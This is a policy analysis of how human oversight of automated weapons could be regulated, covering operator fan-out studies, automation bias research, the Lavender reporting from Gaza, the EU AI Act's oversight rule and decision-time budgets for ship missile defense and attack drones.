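### Separate authorities that armed forces already have

Supporters of regulation can reply that armed forces already accept separate certifying authorities for dangerous equipment. Britain created its Military Aviation Authority in 2010, after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The authority belongs to the Ministry of Defence but is separate from the commands that fly the aircraft. In the United States, the Energy Department and the Pentagon share responsibility for the safety of nuclear weapons. Since 1968, the weapons' designers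 have worked to limit the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and to one in a million in an accident such as a fire.

These examples show that strict standards and a second authority with its own experts are possible despite secrecy and military need. They are good evidence against the claim that a defense ministry can never regulate itself.

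These standards offer less guidance on choosing targets. Military airworthiness mainly concerns whether an aircraft can fly without endangering its crew or people on the ground. An airworthiness authority could have required the Tornado to have a better warning of transponder failure, but it would have had no authority over the label on an American missile battery's screen. The nuclear limits concern accidental detonation, so a warhead could meet them even if a false alarm led a government to launch it deliberately.

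A nuclear weapon also sits unused almost all of the time, so its designers can add locks and procedures that take time to undo. An air-defense crew, however, may have to stop one launch and allow another within the same minute. A weapons authority modeled on these examples could reasonably refuse to approve a console on which "ready" sometimes means "fire". But certifying that a crew will identify aircraft correctly during an attack would take evidence that neither airworthiness rules nor limits on accidental detonation require.

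## How many armed drones one operator can supervise

A certifier would also need evidence of how many weapons one person can supervise. Armed services would like that number to be high because, as *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) points out, fewer operators need less training and cost less. But a clear display is of little use to an operator who has no time to look at it, so an army that gave each operator too many drones could undo most of the benefit of the other requirements.

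### Fan-out

Roboticists use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can effectively operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long an operator can leave a robot alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to put it right. Each robot goes through a cycle of length NT + IT and occupies the operator for IT of it, so the fan-out is

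FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs the operator for 15. The estimate is 60/15 + 1, or five drones. Each one takes 15 seconds out of every 75, or 20 percent of the operator's time, so five keep the operator constantly busy. The operator could keep up only if the drones needed attention in perfect rotation.

In practice people can't work like that. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. A 70 percent limit allows three of these drones, since a fourth would bring the operator to 80 percent. (The workload rule in the sample standard, which left 30 percent of each minute free, is the same limit.)

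The basic formula also assumes that the operator attends to a drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add the waiting time (WT):

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each drone waits 15 seconds, the estimate falls to 60/(15 + 15) + 1, or three. A drone may wait because the operator is dealing with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs attention.

This version is fairly crude. It counts the time a drone spends waiting as time the operator is busy, although an operator with three such drones would be busy for only half of each 90-second cycle. Waiting also grows with the number of drones, so a delay measured with four is probably too short for ten. Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula as an upper limit, not as an exact prediction of how many drones a person could control.

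The limit also depends on the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that when Olsen and Wood tested the idea on simulated search robots in *Fan-out*, returns diminished beyond about eight robots. In the 2014 paper's own experiments, which used very simple robots, some tasks showed no such plateau.

### What operators managed in simulators

Mary Cummings, who later argued for certifying weapons instead of banning them, tested how many missiles one operator can supervise. In an experiment published in 2007, she and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 highly autonomous missiles in a flight simulator. The participants had to redirect missiles to urgent new targets while doing other tasks of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain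 compared this with a similar decline among air traffic controllers who manage 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11. The two researchers also proposed the 70 percent threshold as a general guide to staffing.

The task behind those results was to match missiles to targets that someone had already designated as worth hitting. The results are sometimes used to argue that one person can supervise 12 weapons, but they provide little evidence about how many targets a person could examine in the same period.

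Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment used only four simulated drones, which attacked enemy air defenses. Twelve people, mostly reserve officer trainees or serving officers, each used one of four versions of the software:

- The first listed the schedule as text.
- The second showed it as a timeline.
- The third also highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to relieve them.
- The fourth armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

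When Cummings and Mitchell put the delays measured in the busier sessions into the formula, the predicted number of drones per operator fell by 36 to 67 percent. Most of the waiting came from drones whose problem the operator hadn't noticed. Some operators forgot to fire, for example, and others let a drone fly into a danger area. Even with automatic firing the prediction fell by 36 percent, so operators were still losing track of drones.

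People using the version that suggested schedule changes became absorbed in perfecting the plan and neglected the drones that needed them, and long queues formed late in the sessions. Designers had added the suggestions to reduce workload, but they seem to have produced a new design-induced error. Only three people used each version, however, so the comparison is shaky, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalizing from it.

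Porat and colleagues tested experienced military drone operators on two parts of their job separately. The first was monitoring aircraft systems, such as the engine and the communications link. Using a paper checklist, five operators took about five minutes to check one drone, and they found monitoring five drones exhausting. Designers then improved the display in stages until a single icon on a map showed each drone's status, and the same operators could monitor 15 to 17 drones. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because the operators had already worked with the earlier versions.

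Designers also added graphs that showed how each reading had changed over time. The time needed to find the source of a fault fell from an average of 13 minutes to under five in most cases, but operators managed fewer drones, only about ten, because they gave more of their attention to investigating faults.

The second part of the job was to direct the missions and cameras. Ten experienced operators each used three drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Seven gave up before the end. A later test gave operators better tools and a simpler task. One person could then handle three drones but missed 3 percent of the vehicles leaving a building, compared with 1 percent for a team of three. With four video feeds, people felt lost, and some ignored one feed.

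So the same kind of operator who could keep 15 aircraft healthy could make sense of the pictures from no more than three. For some machines, even one per person may be too many. A single operator who both drove and observed through one ground robot missed 6 percent of the obstacles in its path, while two people who divided the work missed 3 percent. (These groups were very small, with three single operators and six people working in pairs.)

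### One commander and a hundred robots

The figure most favorable to large fleets, 100 robots per operator, comes from OFFSET, a program of field trials run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In November 2021 two people took turns commanding a mixed swarm of small aircraft and ground robots at an army training site in Kentucky. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

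The commander wore a virtual reality headset and worked from a room with no view of the robots. Before each mission the team wrote a plan in several phases, and the commander started them one by one. The commander could also order a search of a building, and the software would assign suitable robots nearby. On the main days of data collection the swarm had 81 to 93 real robots and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

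Giving orders to groups makes such numbers possible. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that sending one command to many robots reduces the interaction time for each. If a 15-second order moves ten drones, each uses 1.5 seconds of the operator's time. With a neglect time of 60 seconds, the fan-out rises from 5 to 41.

Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. They classified 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours. That is impressive for people working long days in the cold with unreliable equipment, but the result is weaker than it looks because some of the workload data were missing or unreliable. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a different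 task, even though the commander's job was largely visual. The noise meter malfunctioned during every shift.

Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years. Other team members served as safety spotters and changed the batteries, and an experimenter passed on radio messages. The two commanders shared the job in the final session, which had the largest swarm. "One person" therefore refers only to giving the robots orders, and an army that copied the arrangement would need many more people.

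The most important limitation for armed drones is that nobody had to identify a target. Printed tags similar to barcodes stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs. A robot's camera read a tag, and software looked up what it represented. In combat, a drone's camera might show a man carrying a long object, and someone would have to decide whether it was a rifle.

*FleetScape* (2026) applied the same fan-out calculation to civilian drones, using it to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 for a study of inspection flights. In pilot studies, each drone needed its operator about every 263 seconds, and a manual takeover lasted about 38 seconds, including an estimated five to understand the situation. If every interruption were a manual takeover, one person could handle about seven drones, but other interruptions, such as relaunching a charged drone, took different amounts of time.

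*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that a person who rescued ten robot arms whenever they got stuck would be busy between 8.5 and 30.8 percent of the time, depending on the task. By the 70 percent rule, that person could supervise at least 22 arms. But the estimate comes from tests of a single robot, and the paper warns that an average doesn't limit how many robots need help at once or how long they wait. It suggests pausing a stuck robot until the person is free. Pausing is harmless in a laboratory, but a drone left circling over a battlefield might run out of power or get shot down.

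### Judging several strikes at once

Operators of armed drones may have to steer them, monitor them and approve their attacks. Autopilots have taken over much of the steering, and good displays make monitoring quick. Approving an attack means working out what the drone has found, who is nearby and whether anything has changed since the mission began. Software can collect the relevant pictures, but the operator still has to look at them and work out what they show.

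In a hypothetical example, one operator supervises 100 drones. Each sends a request for permission to attack once every 100 minutes on average, and checking a request takes 30 seconds. The operator therefore gets about one request a minute and is busy half the time, well below the 70 percent limit. But the requests don't arrive evenly. If they arrive independently, about one minute in 12 will have three or more, which take at least a minute and a half to check.

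Drones that fly together would also find targets at about the same time. If ten of them reach a defended village and all send attack requests within the same minute, the operator has five minutes of checking to do, even though the average workload over the whole mission might still look manageable.

When an operator doesn't respond in time, some targets escape if the drones need approval to fire. But if the drones attack unless someone objects, as in the most automated version of Cummings and Mitchell's simulator, they attack some targets that no person has checked.

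### What civil drone rules can offer

The United States has proposed a rule for routine civil drone flights beyond visual line of sight. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), it would require an operations supervisor and a flight coordinator to oversee each operation, and neither would need a pilot certificate. A military standard could also make particular people responsible for each operation, but this approach doesn't establish how many drones they can watch well.

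The rule is not yet final. In January 2026, the FAA reopened the proposal for comments on how drones and piloted aircraft should detect each other and which should give way. The White House's regulatory review office received the final version on 10 July and was still reviewing it on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

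Even a high limit on how many civil drones one operator can supervise would be a poor precedent for armed drones. A delivery company mainly has to keep its drones working and away from other aircraft, which is similar to the monitoring that Porat's operators could do for 15 drones. A delivery drone in difficulty can often turn back or land, and no one ever has to decide whether it should kill a person. Adams has linked the swarm trials to delivery fleets, but The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person* quotes a statement in which Adams said the work was a first step and not "a final solution".

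### Whether a legal cap could work

The simplest cap would limit each operator to, say, three armed drones. Porat's results give some reason to choose three. The cap would be much clearer than a duty to avoid excessive workload, and a commander could check compliance by counting drones and operators.

But an army and a regulator might count an operator's drones differently. Porat and colleagues tested a pair of drones that one person "handled and operated as one system", with the second following the first. OFFSET's commanders gave orders to whole groups. A lawyer could argue that either arrangement was a single weapon, so the law would have to count every vehicle that can carry out an attack.

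A legal cap based on how many drones one person can watch could also favor displays that give operators less information. The operators who had graphs managed fewer drones than those who had only icons, but they were better at finding out what was wrong.

Automation creates a larger problem. The times below are invented, but they show how a drone that does more of the work can raise the fan-out while its operator learns less:

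| What the drone does alone | NT | IT | Fan-out | What the operator has seen before approving an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flies its route while the operator searches the video | 60 s | 60 s | 2 | Video from half the flight |
| Searches the video and shows a clip of anything suspicious | 120 s | 15 s | 9 | One clip |
| Identifies a target and asks for approval | 300 s | 3 s | 101 | A label and perhaps a still picture |

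Under a cap of three drones per operator, an army could assign an operator three of the last kind. The operator would be busy about 3 percent of the time, so this would also easily meet a workload limit. The operator would have plenty of time to look more closely, but neither limit requires it, and an operator who had seen a hundred correct labels might not bother.

The way researchers measure fan-out makes this hard to notice. Olsen and Goodrich define neglect time by how well the robot performs its task, and they suggest that performance in an assault might be measured by targets destroyed and losses taken. An operator who quickly approves every request could look excellent by that measure. They also observe that people who distrust a robot intervene sooner, which lowers its neglect time. A suspicious operator would therefore get a lower fan-out than a trusting one, even though suspicion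 might prevent a mistaken attack.

A better cap would limit attack decisions instead of the number of drones. An operator could have only one attack request open at a time. The other drones would wait without firing, and unanswered requests would lapse. The console would show the evidence behind each target label, and testers would measure how long ordinary operators need to catch wrong labels. The army could then let one person monitor 100 drones in flight, as long as they didn't all attack at once.

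The cap would also need to limit the total number of decisions. An operator who spent 30 seconds on each check and was busy 70 percent of the time could approve 84 attacks an hour, and none of these experiments shows that anyone can judge targets well at that pace.

This arrangement would have military disadvantages. Many of the small aircraft in the OFFSET trials could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes, so some drones would have to land before the operator reached them. An enemy could also send decoys to fill the queue. Commanders could add operators, but Porat's three-person teams reported the same vehicle more than once in 25 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for a single operator, and took 13 minutes to settle into the task. With armed drones, similar confusion might lead two people to attack the same target, or each to assume that the other had checked it. Defenses against incoming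 missiles can't wait in a queue, so they would need a separate rule.

A cap on decisions is therefore workable for drones that can wait, and it gives supporters of design standards a more precise demand than "adequate" supervision. But it restrains only weapons that need an operator's approval to attack. If a drone attacks without requesting approval, its interaction time is close to zero and its fan-out has no useful limit. An army using such drones would meet any cap because its operators would have no decisions to make. The standard would also have to forbid these drones from attacking without a person's approval, which for that class of weapon is a ban on autonomous attack.

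## Whether legally required human oversight stays real

Requiring a person to approve every attack does little good if that person approves whatever the machine proposes. Civilian governments have more experience with such rules than armies do. They use software to help decide which defendants to release before trial, who gets welfare, and which families to investigate for child neglect, and they often require an official to make the final decision.

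### Forty-one policies and an untested assumption

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents on such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Fourteen emphasize that a person must have discretion over the decision. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

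Green's main finding is that most of the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies require. An agency can satisfy a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by adding an official who signs off on everything. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. London police checking a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct at three times the true rate. US judges made the opposite mistake with risk scores, often rejecting advice to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Explaining the machine's reasoning doesn't reliably help, and in some studies it made people trust wrong advice more.

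Green also found that these policies make it easier for agencies to adopt poor software and then blame the operator. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the software companies and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. (The Army board that wanted to reprimand Patriot's tactical director also looked for fault at the bottom of the chain.)

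Green would therefore assume that human oversight does not work until an agency proves otherwise. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify the choice in writing and show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm and that using it improves their decisions. The public or an elected body would then have to approve its use.

Green found the 41 documents through news stories, academic papers and searches for recent legislation, so they are not a random sample. Most of the evidence also comes from civilian work. Missile crews train for one job and may oversee an automated system better than a judge using a risk score does, but an army could test this.

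### What an override rate can show

An obvious test of human oversight is to count how often people overrule the machine. Polish job centers, for example, used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people and decide what help each could apply for, according to GISWatch, an annual report on technology and rights. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reports that the software put 2 percent of people in one category, 65 percent in another and 33 percent in the last. Clerks could change a person's category.

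If clerks rarely did so, it would be natural to conclude that they were rubber-stamping. But the rate depends on three things:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of classifications that are wrong, c is the share of those that the clerk corrects, and f is the share of correct classifications that the clerk wrongly changes. Three invented offices show the problem:

| Office | e | c | f | Override rate | Wrong after review |
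|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 100% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| B | 20% | 5% | 0% | 1% | 19% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 20% | 19% | 27% |

Offices A and B override the machine equally often, although A's clerks catch every mistake and B's catch almost none. Office C overrides the machine most often and nearly triples the number of errors. European and British guidance that Green discusses treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the machine too often. That approach could penalize office A and approve office C.

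Polish clerks also had reasons other than trust in the software to leave a category unchanged. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the system logged each change and required the clerk to type a justification. A study of the same job centers, *How Context Matters*, found that policy, organization, professional norms and technology all shaped how staff oversaw the algorithm. A clerk who disagrees with a category may leave it unchanged because the queue is long, so an unchanged category doesn't show that the clerk agreed with it.

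Child-welfare workers in the United States seem to use their software more selectively. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of the workers' discussions and found that they disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones. The workers weren't rubber-stamping the scores, but the same habit would be little reassurance in a missile battery, where the most important label is an alarming one, like the extreme scores they heeded.

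### Experiments with aircraft and advice

Researchers need to know which answers are wrong to measure how many errors people catch, and an experiment lets them arrange this. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) showed pictures of aircraft to about 9,000 adults in nine countries and asked whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

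People with the least background in AI had about a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25 percent among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence. If they are right, a short course on AI could leave operators more trusting than no course. But nobody in the experiment took a course, so other differences between the groups may explain the pattern. The figures also include changes from wrong answers to right ones.

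In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) did count errors. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials (20 of 516), versus 9.0 percent (143 of 1,592) for civilians.

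Those totals include trials in which the AI was right. In the study's statistical model, cadets had about an 8 percent chance of switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong, compared with about 18 percent for civilians. This is probably the better measure of automation bias, and the gap between the groups is still large.

It is less clear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI and had scored 77 percent in practice rounds, against 52 percent for civilians, but they still did better after the researchers adjusted for both differences. The civilians had also taken part three years before the cadets. Military training may well have helped, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge that their study can't prove it.

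They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that whatever protected cadets from bad advice did not make them better at accepting good advice. This figure is hard to interpret. The 516 trials are about the number expected if the researchers counted every easy round with AI advice, so "rejecting" correct advice seems to include people who were already right and kept their answer.

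Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, compared with 4.6 percent otherwise. Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Real operators would also depend on someone else to describe the machine honestly.

Both experiments probably understate the problem on a missile console. Participants gave an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an air-defense screen usually shows the computer's label from the start. The experiments also couldn't measure errors of omission, which matter most when the weapon fires unless someone stops it.

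A more accurate machine may make its operator less careful. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review of research in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a battery's computer improves from mislabeling 5 percent of friendly aircraft to mislabeling 1 percent, while the share of those errors that its operator misses rises from 20 to 60 percent. The rate of uncaught errors still falls, from 1 percent to 0.6 percent. But the operator used to prevent four mistakes per hundred friendly aircraft and now prevents fewer than one. A law that relies on the operator would add very little protection, even though the weapon had become safer.

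### Twenty seconds for a target in Gaza

The best-known report of people approving targets in name only during war concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call that the army had let officers adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why it had selected a person. In the extract published by Longreads (2024), one source says that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". The source reports typically spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

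The Washington Times (2024) reports that Abraham relied on six unnamed intelligence officers who were directly involved. According to Fortune (2024), the investigation also found that the military had previously allowed such assassinations only after a thorough assessment identified the target as a senior Hamas operative.

The Israeli military disputes this account. In a response quoted by The Conversation, it says analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, reports that the military describes the software as a tool for managing intelligence. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), on the international law blog Opinio Juris, reports that the military rejects "outright" the claim that its AI tools serve a policy of killing tens of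 thousands of people.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, also think that the early claim that operators had only 20 seconds was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept.

The 20-second figure comes from one person's description of their own habits, so it is weak evidence about the average check. The military's reply describes what analysts must do, but checks can be careless even under strict rules, and the reply doesn't establish how long analysts took or how many targets they rejected. Records of review times and rejected targets would help show how careful the checks were, especially if someone outside the unit re-examined a sample of the approvals.

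If the source's account is accurate, several of the proposed remedies would not have solved the problem. Lavender recommended targets but did not fire, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered it. The twenty-second check was also four times as long as the minimum ARI proposes, so it would have met that minimum. The content of the check was a bigger problem than its length, because checking a target's sex could catch a woman listed by mistake but not the wrong man.

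RUSI suggests that automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue would explain such hurried reviews. An army can reduce the pressure and fatigue by changing its orders and adding staff. If commanders had instead decided to accept a high risk of error, better displays and rested analysts would have changed little, because the rules of engagement would have allowed what the analysts were doing.

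### Measures that may improve the check

Some evidence suggests that armies and agencies could improve checking, although much of it lacks useful numbers. Green thinks one promising method is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. An air-defense console could do this by hiding the computer's label until the operator had looked at a track's speed, height and course. Green cites experiments in which the method improved decisions but doesn't report by how much. The method takes time, so it would suit a drone waiting for permission better than a battery under missile attack.

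Other interface changes could backfire. According to research that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin summarize, the most effective designs make people verify the output for themselves, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A rule requiring an explanation with every target label might therefore make operators less skeptical.

The best figure on the effect of training in military participants is the gap of about ten percentage points between the cadets and the civilians when the AI was wrong, though some of that gap may have other causes. Green reports that in earlier studies training reduced some aspects of automation bias but did not eliminate it, and that the bias persisted even when people had explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

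Accountability depends heavily on which decisions people have to justify. Some of the agencies in Green's survey require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for an override, and Green considers this worth evaluating. The requirement may stop officials from overruling good advice on a whim. But if officials don't have to explain agreeing, a tired one has a reason to agree, and a Polish clerk might have had the same reason. An army could correct this by also asking operators to justify a random sample of their approvals.

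The evidence for a compulsory delay is weaker still. The harder rounds of Horowitz and Kahn's experiment raised the rate of switching by about three percentage points, but they combined time pressure with pictures that hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown.

### The European Union's oversight rule

The EU's AI Act probably contains the most detailed legal duty of this kind. Its oversight rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it can serve only as a model for a weapons rule.

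This model is also untried. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from a privacy research group, shows that the EU postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

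Those standards matter because the article sets no measure for "effectively." Its only requirement on automation bias is that developers enable overseers "to remain aware" of it. A company could argue that an on-screen warning is enough, but the research Green describes gives little reason to expect a warning to work. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

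The article is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Before anyone acts on a match, two competent people must verify it separately. If each misses one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if both defer to the same score, they will do little better than one person. The EU or a member state can waive the second check for police and border officers if it considers the requirement disproportionate, although police may arrest someone because of a match.

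### What an army would have to prove

These findings are a strong argument against a rule that merely requires a person to approve each attack, and against Patriot's old requirement for "positive human control".

The failures in the survey are much weaker evidence against a standard that measures how well the person performs. Green found no policy that required an agency to test people and an algorithm together before adopting the algorithm. The failures therefore involved untested oversight, and they can't establish that tested oversight would fail too. They do suggest that an army should have to show that its oversight works before it gets any credit for having a human involved.

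An army could test whether oversight is real by giving the same simulated tracks, some of them mislabeled, to the machine alone, to a crew without the machine's labels, and to the crew and machine together. Suppose the machine alone fires on 20 of 1,000 friendly aircraft. If adding the crew reduces that to 18, the crew's approval is close to a formality, and the difference could easily be chance. If adding the crew reduces it to 5 without letting more missiles through, the oversight is real, at least in the simulator.

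International texts have not gone this far. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote a political declaration on military AI that urges states to train personnel to reduce the risk of automation bias. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it as of October 2024. Like the UN draft, the declaration doesn't call on armies to measure how much bias remains.

If a crew fails the test, whether Green's approach favors a ban depends on how far the machine can be trusted and how much judgement the decision needs. Green would let a trustworthy machine make most or all of the decisions that need little judgement, and would have people decide alone when the machine is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of judgement. Recognizing a ballistic missile is closer to the first case, and deciding whether a man carrying a long object is a fighter is closer to the second. An army following this approach might keep an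 automatic mode for missile defense, if it could show that the mode was safe around friendly aircraft, but stop using software to recommend people as targets.

Supporters of a ban can reasonably object that the army would be evaluating its own weapon. Green relies on public review to prevent this, but an army would keep much of the evidence secret. A legislative committee could see the results in private, but it would need its own experts to notice if the testers had used too few mislabeled aircraft.

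Green also thinks some uses of algorithms are unacceptable however accurate the algorithms are, and warns that effective oversight could make those uses harder to oppose. Campaigners who object to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity could likewise argue that a crew's good test scores could make the weapons harder to oppose.

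## How much time combat leaves for human judgement

A crew that catches most wrong labels in a simulator can do the same in combat only if it has time to check them. A rough time budget shows how the available seconds are spent and whether a better interface could save any of them.

### A ship under missile attack

For a ship facing a missile that skims the sea, the time left for a decision is

decision time = (detection distance − closest safe interception) / missile speed − interceptor's flight time − time for tracking and launch

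In *Integrated Ship Defense*, Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001) put the detection distance at about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km), mainly because the Earth's curvature hides low-flying missiles that are farther away. The supersonic missile they describe covers half a nautical mile a second, which is realistic, since the manufacturer BrahMos gives a speed of about Mach 2.8 for its missile. *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, a Navy training text, gives Mach 0.9 for subsonic missiles.

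The other figures below are assumptions. The ship must stop the missile at least 2 km away, its interceptor flies at Mach 2, and tracking and launch together take six seconds.

| | Subsonic missile | Supersonic missile |
|---|---|---|
| Time from horizon to ship | 61 s | 20 s |
| Less the last 2 km | 7 s | 2 s |
| Less the interceptor's flight | 3 s | 3 s |
| Less tracking and launch | 6 s | 6 s |
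| Left for a decision | 45 s | 9 s |

Prengaman and colleagues say a manual decision typically takes 15 seconds, and conclude that nobody can make one against the supersonic missile. One person has time to make three such decisions in a row against the subsonic missile, so could not handle four missiles arriving at once.

These budgets also assume only one shot. If each shot has a probability p of stopping the missile, M independent shots stop it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^M. With p at 0.8, one shot lets through 20 percent of missiles, two let through 4 percent, and three let through 0.8 percent. If the crew waits to see whether the first shot missed before firing again, which adds two seconds for looking and two for launching, the decision time against the subsonic missile falls to about 35 seconds. The supersonic missile arrives too soon for such a second shot, even if the crew spends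 no time deciding.

Engineers can add time, though mostly not through the interface. If an aircraft spots the supersonic missile 40 nautical miles out and passes the track to the ship, the crew has 80 seconds before impact instead of 20. Faster interceptors help too. In an example from Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem*, a ship detects a Mach 1 missile 56 km away and takes ten seconds to react. A Mach 3 interceptor meets the missile 39 km out, compared with about 26 km for a Mach 1 interceptor. The US Navy's director of surface warfare, quoted in CSIS's *Operations in the Red Sea* (2024), said a ship should engage at the longest possible range to give itself "decision space".

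Crews in the Red Sea have worked within time limits like these. The captain of the destroyer USS Mason told the CBS program *60 Minutes* that the ship could detect Houthi anti-ship ballistic missiles when they were one to two minutes away, which left 9 to 15 seconds for a decision. According to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, the Mason and three other warships had shot down more than a dozen of these missiles by early 2024. Trained people can therefore decide to fire that quickly, but it is less clear that they can recognize a friendly aircraft that quickly. The Gettysburg's crew failed to do so in the Red Sea that December.

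Crews can also fail to use the time they have. According to Station HYPO, a history blog, the first missile fired at the USS Stark in 1987 was launched from 22.5 nautical miles away, about two minutes before impact. A lookout saw the launch but mistook it for something on the surface. When the lookout later reported a missile, nobody passed the report to the officer directing the defense. A better alert might have saved much of those two minutes, but an alert can't give a crew fifteen seconds when only nine are available.

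### A drone looking for trucks

The Hornet is an American-designed attack drone that Ukraine uses against vehicles far behind the front. Its specifications are unofficial, and Militarnyi's *American Hornet* relies partly on Russian studies of wreckage. Aeronaut.media gives a cruising speed of 100 to 120 km/h, a dive speed of 200 to 300 km/h, an altitude of 300 to 500 meters and a flight time of up to two hours.

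If the drone flies at 100 km/h at an altitude of 400 meters and its camera picks out a parked truck 2 km ahead, it reaches the start of a 45-degree dive after 58 seconds. If tracking and radio delay take six of those seconds, the operator has about 52 seconds to decide whether to attack. At a dive speed of 200 km/h, the operator then has another 10 seconds to call off the attack.

That is close to the 45 seconds for the subsonic missile, but the drone, unlike the ship, can circle. Five more minutes of looking would use about 4 percent of a two-hour flight. While it circles, the truck might drive under some trees or someone might shoot the drone down, but the delay usually won't kill the operator.

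Wartime pressure seems, from these calculations, to take at least three forms, which the argument for a ban tends to treat as one. A ship's crew has little time because the missile is fast and the horizon is near. A drone's operator may have plenty of time until jamming cuts the link. A planner working through a list of buildings may be short of time only because a commander wants many of them hit that day.

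### When jamming cuts the link

Ukraine introduced AI targeting on a large scale in its short-range attack drones in 2025 and in its mid-range drones in 2026. The software can steer a drone to its target after the operator has lost contact (Axe, 2026, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*). A defense source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions against targets in Russia in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*).

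Whether a person can select the target depends on when the link fails. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video in which a drone repeatedly loses its signal, displays a message that it is awaiting target confirmation, and locks on within about six seconds. If the operator gave that confirmation, a person selected the target, and the US directive would probably class the weapon as semi-autonomous even if the link failed during the dive. If the link fails before anyone confirms a target, the drone has to turn back, circle, crash or select a target autonomously.

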